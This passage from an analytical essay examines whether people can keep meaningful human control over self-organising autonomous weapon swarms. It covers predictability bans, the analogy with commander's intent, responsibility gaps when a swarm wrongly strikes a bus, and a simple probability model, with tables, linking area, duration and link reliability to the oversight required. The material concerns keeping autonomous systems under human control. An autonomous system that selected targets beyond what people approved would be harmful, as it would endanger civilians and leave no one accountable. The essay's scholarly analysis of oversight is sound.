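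A ban on unpredictable weapons would affect swarms more than most other weapons, and its effect would depend heavily on the wording. A swarm can take a different route over a town on every flight and still be unable to fire at anything a person has not approved. A ban that covered unpredictable movement would therefore rule out nearly all self-organisation, while one that covered only unpredictable choice of targets would allow swarms that organise their own flying.

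### Whether people can control a self-organising weapon

Meaningful human control is a contested standard, but it centrally requires people to keep enough understanding of and influence over a use of force to be accountable for it. It can be stricter than the American standard of appropriate judgement. A commander may meet the American standard by carefully judging whether to launch a weapon that nobody can recall, yet have little control over what it does after launch.

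In 2016 a UN meeting of experts discussed future attacks by swarms of autonomous weapons. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote the chair's summary, which said it was "unclear how meaningful human control could be maintained over the use of force".

Hälterlein (2025) gives a theoretical argument for this doubt in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*. In a self-organising swarm, a small local change can have a disproportionately large effect on the group, and nobody can list every behaviour that might result. Hälterlein concludes that neither a supervisor on the loop nor pre-programmed limits can eliminate the risk of attacks on unintended targets.

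The same property makes swarms attractive. Researchers who study complex systems say a group is at the "edge of chaos" when it is orderly enough to hold together but loose enough to adapt. Armed forces want swarms in roughly this state, and Hälterlein describes their problem as the danger of governing either too much or too little. Commanders who tighten control lose the adaptability they wanted, but if they loosen it they may fail in the mission or kill the wrong people. Hälterlein therefore thinks the law itself needs rethinking.

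Hälterlein is right that the risk cannot be zero, but the law requires feasible precautions, not zero risk, for any weapon. If every weapon in a swarm stays locked until a person approves its target, the swarm's movements can be unpredictable without making its targets unpredictable too.

The argument is stronger against swarms that choose their own targets. To judge proportionality, a commander must weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. The commander cannot do this if nobody can estimate how often the swarm's collective choice will be wrong.

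Ekelhof and Persi Paoli do not think loss of control is inevitable. They point out that debates about autonomous weapons have mostly imagined one operator controlling one or a few weapons. People can control a swarm through the orders they give, the architecture that distributes tasks and the method its members use to coordinate. In the 30-minute case, the order sets the area, the time and the kind of vehicle. The architecture determines which machines must receive a command to stop. The coordination method could require two drones to identify a vehicle independently before either may strike it.

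This shows that human control is possible in principle, but not that people have enough control over any particular swarm. Choosing an architecture gives people control only if they know how the group will behave under it, and engineers cannot yet predict that in general.

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich favour central control for missions in which failure could kill people, but central control doesn't guarantee human authority. A central computer can choose targets without human approval, just as a leaderless swarm can. A self-organising swarm that needs human approval for every strike may therefore be under closer human control than a centrally commanded one that doesn't.

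### Commander's intent without soldiers

Scharre and others suggest commanding swarms much as armies command human units under mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hälterlein describes the ultimate goal as a swarm that adapts to its surroundings in line with the commander's intent.

Suppose a commander orders a platoon to stop enemy vehicles from crossing a bridge, and the lieutenant finds refugees walking beside the vehicles. The order didn't mention refugees, but the lieutenant knows its purpose and can wait, ask for instructions or block the road somewhere else. If the commander insists on firing into the crowd, the lieutenant can refuse, and must do so by law if the order is clearly criminal. If the lieutenant fires anyway, a court can try both.

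A swarm given the same order works from a description of the target and a map. Unless its designers wrote a rule about refugees, nothing in its software would stop it from carrying out the order. It cannot object on moral or legal grounds, and punishing it would be pointless.

Supporters of the analogy can rightly point out that soldiers also panic, take revenge and disobey lawful orders, and that no commander can predict exactly what a platoon will do. A swarm may avoid some of these failures. But a commander can give a platoon a broad order partly because every soldier in it also has legal duties. Robots have none, so those duties fall on the people who design, approve and command the swarm. They need to make up for the missing judgement with narrower orders, permissions that expire sooner and better evidence about what the swarm will do.

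The analogy works much better for searching and flying than for killing. An order to "find the convoy and keep it in sight" leaves a swarm a lot of freedom, and a misunderstanding may cause only a delay. An order to "stop the convoy" leaves the swarm to decide what counts as the convoy and how much harm is acceptable.

The RAND analysts Arquilla and Ronfeldt, who were early supporters of swarming and promoted it to the American military, doubted that real swarms should be fully autonomous. Hälterlein reports that they wanted someone to keep "topsight", an overall view of the situation. In the bridge example, this person would need to see the refugees, not just the drones' positions, before the swarm attacked.

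### When no single member caused the harm

Suppose a swarm may strike a vehicle only if three drones report that it is probably military. One drone has dust on its lens, another has a bad angle, and a shadow distorts the third's view. All three report a military truck, and a fourth drone destroys what turns out to be a bus. The fourth drone followed its rules, the operator approved a task that was lawful at the time, and the programmers never told any drone to attack buses.

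The main reply is that the commander who released the swarm is responsible for what it does. Investigators don't have to find the decisive drone, just as they don't have to find the decisive fragment of an artillery shell. The commander chose to use a swarm and knew its drones would act together. Holding commanders responsible also gives them a strong reason to demand good test results and to refuse a swarm they don't understand.

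But answering for an attack is different from being guilty of a crime. War crimes usually require some degree of intent, knowledge or recklessness. If the commander relied on thorough tests and had no warning, a court might find that nobody committed a crime even though civilians died. The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't clearly fill this gap, because it applies to commanders who knew or should have known of crimes by their subordinates and failed to prevent or punish them, and a drone cannot commit a crime. Just Security also says it is unclear how the doctrine would apply to the commander in the scattered-tanks example.

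Even if no individual goes to prison, a state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation. The armed forces can discipline a commander for carelessness that falls short of a crime. People outside the chain of command may also be at fault, such as an engineer who concealed a failed test.

The reply is fair only if the commander had the information and the means to act on it. If the operator's display kept showing a working link for two minutes after the link had failed, blaming the commander alone would let the people who approved the display avoid responsibility.

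Investigators would need good records to tell these cases apart. The Senate draft's requirement to keep target-selection data and logic would help, but a swarm's records would also have to include messages between its members. Without those messages, investigators could fully reconstruct the fourth drone's decision and still not know why the first three had agreed.

### What the degree of oversight depends on

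The amount of oversight an attack needs depends largely on how long the commander's original judgement is likely to remain true, and how quickly someone can act when it stops being true. A simple model shows how the area and duration affect the first of these. Suppose groups of civilians enter at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per square kilometre per hour. In an area of $A$ square kilometres, the chance that none enters within $t$ hours is

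$$P=e^{-\lambda A t}$$

The rates in the table are invented, and real civilians follow roads and flee in groups, but the comparison is still useful.

| Place | Groups entering per km² per hour | Area | Time | Chance that no civilians enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 0.05 | 4 km² | 30 minutes | 90% |
| Edge of a town | 2 | 4 km² | 30 minutes | 2% |
| Edge of a town | 2 | 1 km² | 30 minutes | 37% |
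| Edge of a town | 2 | 1 km² | 5 minutes | 85% |

The same 30-minute permission is far riskier near the town than in the desert. Planners can reduce the risk by shrinking the area or shortening the time, and in this model cutting the area to a quarter has the same effect as cutting the time to a quarter. Near the town, even the smallest permission in the table leaves a 15 per cent chance that civilians will enter, so these limits alone would be a poor safeguard.

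The type of target matters because a civilian object is much more likely to be mistaken for a military truck than for a missile diving at a warship. People are even harder to identify as lawful targets, since a fighter may look like a civilian and may surrender at any moment. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration and the presence of civilians.

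The power to stop a swarm is of little use if the order does not reach every armed drone. If each of 20 drones has an independent 99 per cent chance of receiving it, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one will miss it. Repeating the order would almost remove this risk if the failures were random. It would not help against a jammer that blocks every message, so permissions that expire automatically are safer than those that last until someone cancels them.

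These factors suggest roughly the following levels of oversight, though no treaty sets them out in this form.

| Situation | Oversight that seems sufficient |
|---|---|
| Missiles approaching a warship in open sea | Limits set beforehand, and a way to stop the defence |
| A known tank formation in open desert, with a reliable link | One approval for the group, a power to stop, and a permission that expires within minutes |
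| Trucks on a road that civilians also use | Approval of each target from a current picture that shows its surroundings |
| The same road with an unreliable link | The same approval, with drones that hold fire whenever they lose contact |
| People on foot in a town | Approval of each target by someone with time to study it, or no attack |

The requirements in the lower rows call for more decisions than one operator could make for a large armed swarm. Commanders could add operators or arm fewer of the drones, which would also lower the chance of at least one wrongful strike. If they loosen the approvals to keep up with the swarm, operators will check each target less carefully as the number of drones grows.
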